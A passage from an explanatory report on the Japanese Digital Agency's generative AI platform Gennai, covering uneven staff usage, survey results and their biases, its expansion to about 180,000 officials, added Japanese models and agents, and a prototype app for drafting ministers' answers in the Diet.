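Use was also uneven. The agency counted 184 people who used Gennai at least 100 times in the three months and 178 who used it fewer than five times. Junior officials and specialists hired from the private sector tended to use it heavily, while half of the section chiefs never used it. The Cabinet's AI plan of December 2025, which the Digital Agency quoted in a March 2026 briefing, called for a way to get senior officials to lead by example. The passage addresses the same problem but does not cite the finding about section chiefs.

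At the end of July the agency surveyed its staff and received 110 replies. Of the respondents, 87 (79%) felt that Gennai made their work more efficient. But 80 of the 110 used it at least several times a week, while fewer than a third of all staff used it at all in an average week. Because most replies came from frequent users, the share among all staff was probably well below 79%.

In comments on Gennai, one official said it saved about ten minutes each time it turned rough notes into meeting minutes. Another thought that a help tool for an internal system might save 30 minutes to an hour per question. Others complained that Gennai gave wrong answers even when they pointed it to a specific source, presented errors as facts, or did not cite its sources properly. Several found the models out of date. At the time, staff could choose between Amazon's Nova Lite and two Claude models from Anthropic.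 One person said they constantly compared Gennai with the AI they used at home.

The Digital Agency concluded that generative AI was indispensable to government and effective in saving labour. The evidence shows that many staff wanted the tool, but the finding on labour savings relies on what a self-selected group remembered.

### From one agency to 180,000 officials

The expansion that followed originated with the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who told the government's AI headquarters on 19 December 2025 that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai from the following May. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, the rollout started with a few hundred staff in selected ministries in January 2026, followed in May by a large pilot that reached about 100,000 people at the outset. The pilot is due to run until March 2027, with a target of about 180,000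 officials across all ministries, and full use is planned from fiscal 2027, according to *Government AI "Gennai" Begins Large-Scale Pilot for About 180,000 People* (2026), a report from the news-summary site AiSeek.

In August 2025, Gennai had 20 apps designed for administrative work. A year later, the Digital Agency reported more than 40 apps of all kinds, and officials could enter class 2 information under rules set by their own ministry. In April 2026, the agency released Gennai as open-source software, partly to help local governments and companies build similar systems.

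*Government AI GENAI*, published by the Digital Agency, records that Japanese models joined the American ones in stages. The translation model PLaMo Translate came first, in December 2025, on the day the agency opened a public call for Japanese LLMs. The agency published the results of the call in March 2026 and began trial use of Japanese models on a Japanese cloud platform on 10 July. It had already tried a Japanese model, Swallow, in the first trial, but it gives strategic reasons for the later programme. In its May 2026 slides, the agency wrote of securing Japan's autonomy in AI, and it has quoted a warning in the Cabinet's July 2026 AI plan against relying too heavily on particular companies or models.

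The most recent usage figures come from a survey that the agency ran across the ministries in August and September 2026 and published on 30 October. It drew 6,439 replies, less than 4% of the 180,000. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *71.7% of Users Satisfied with the Government's Generative AI "Gennai"* (2026), 71.7% of those who used Gennai at least once a week were satisfied, and 54.4% felt it saved them an hour or more a week. The agency estimated the average saving at 1.83 hours a week per user, a little under 5% of a 40-hour week.

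AiSeek's *71.7% of Gennai Respondents Satisfied* (2026) gives the satisfaction figure as a share of all respondents. This is almost certainly a misreading, because 31.2% of respondents hardly or never used Gennai, leaving only 68.8% who could judge it. More plausibly, satisfied weekly users made up at most about half of respondents. The saving of 1.83 hours also applies only to users, so multiplying it by 180,000 would greatly overstate the effect.

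The complaints had changed little in a year. Respondents doubted the accuracy of the output or did not know what to use Gennai for. Some worried that work would shift from colleagues who couldn't use AI to those who could. A few took longer over a task with AI but felt they did it better, a benefit that measuring time saved would miss. The agency believed that some non-users had no particular reason for not using Gennai and had just never had an occasion to start. Some staff in its second trial had also seen no need for AI.

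By then the agency had begun to move beyond chat. Apolitical reports the agency's view that limited use of chat-style tools alone had brought little fundamental improvement. On 20 October 2026 the agency published safety standards for Gennai and started to give ministries Agent Chat, which lets officials create and run AI agents through conversation. The revised DS-920 had taken effect seven weeks earlier, so its rule on agents that act without human judgement already applied to whatever officials built. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *AI Agent Environment Opens on "Gennai", the Generative AI for 180,000 Officials*, reported that a personal development environment, GENAI Workbench, should follow by about December.

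### Draft answers for parliament

Ministers in Japan's parliament, the Diet, answer questions largely from texts that officials prepare at short notice, often late in the day. Drafting these texts came up as a use for AI in 2023, and by August 2025 Gennai had an app that searched past answers.

Staff liked the app because its results came with a link and the date of the debate. But one official pointed out that the minutes of some committees took more than a month to appear online, so the app could not find what a minister had told the Diet in the meantime. This is a serious gap because the most recent answer is usually the one that a new answer must not contradict.

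On 3 April 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house's budget committee that the government would also use AI to help draft parliamentary answers. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* (2026) reports that the aim was to reduce officials' workload, and that Matsumoto wanted to be among the first to use the system.

The agency released a prototype app for drafting Diet answers on Gennai on 30 October. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI to Help Prepare Draft Diet Answers* (2026), the app analyses the question, searches past answers, writes a draft, predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions. The contradiction check depends on the records available to the app. If the prototype relies on the same minutes as the search app, it could miss a conflict with an answer given the week before.

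Before the release, 102 officials from 16 ministries, all with experience of the work, helped evaluate the app. According to AiSeek's *Digital Agency Offers Prototype AI for Drafting Diet Answers* (2026), they commented on the layout, ease of use and functions they needed. The agency left output quality to be tested in real work during that autumn's extraordinary Diet session. It warned users that the app could produce credible-looking statements that were false or unsupported, and that the agency did not guarantee the drafts.

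Whether this counts as high-risk under DS-920 depends on how one reads the screening sheet. An official judges every draft, which lowers the risk, but the guideline gives work in sensitive policy fields as an example of work where an error could have serious effects. The official's review is also a weaker safeguard when there is only an hour to prepare an answer, because that leaves little time to check the draft. The agency plans to offer the full version for the ordinary Diet session starting in January 2027, after making changes based on the autumn's results.
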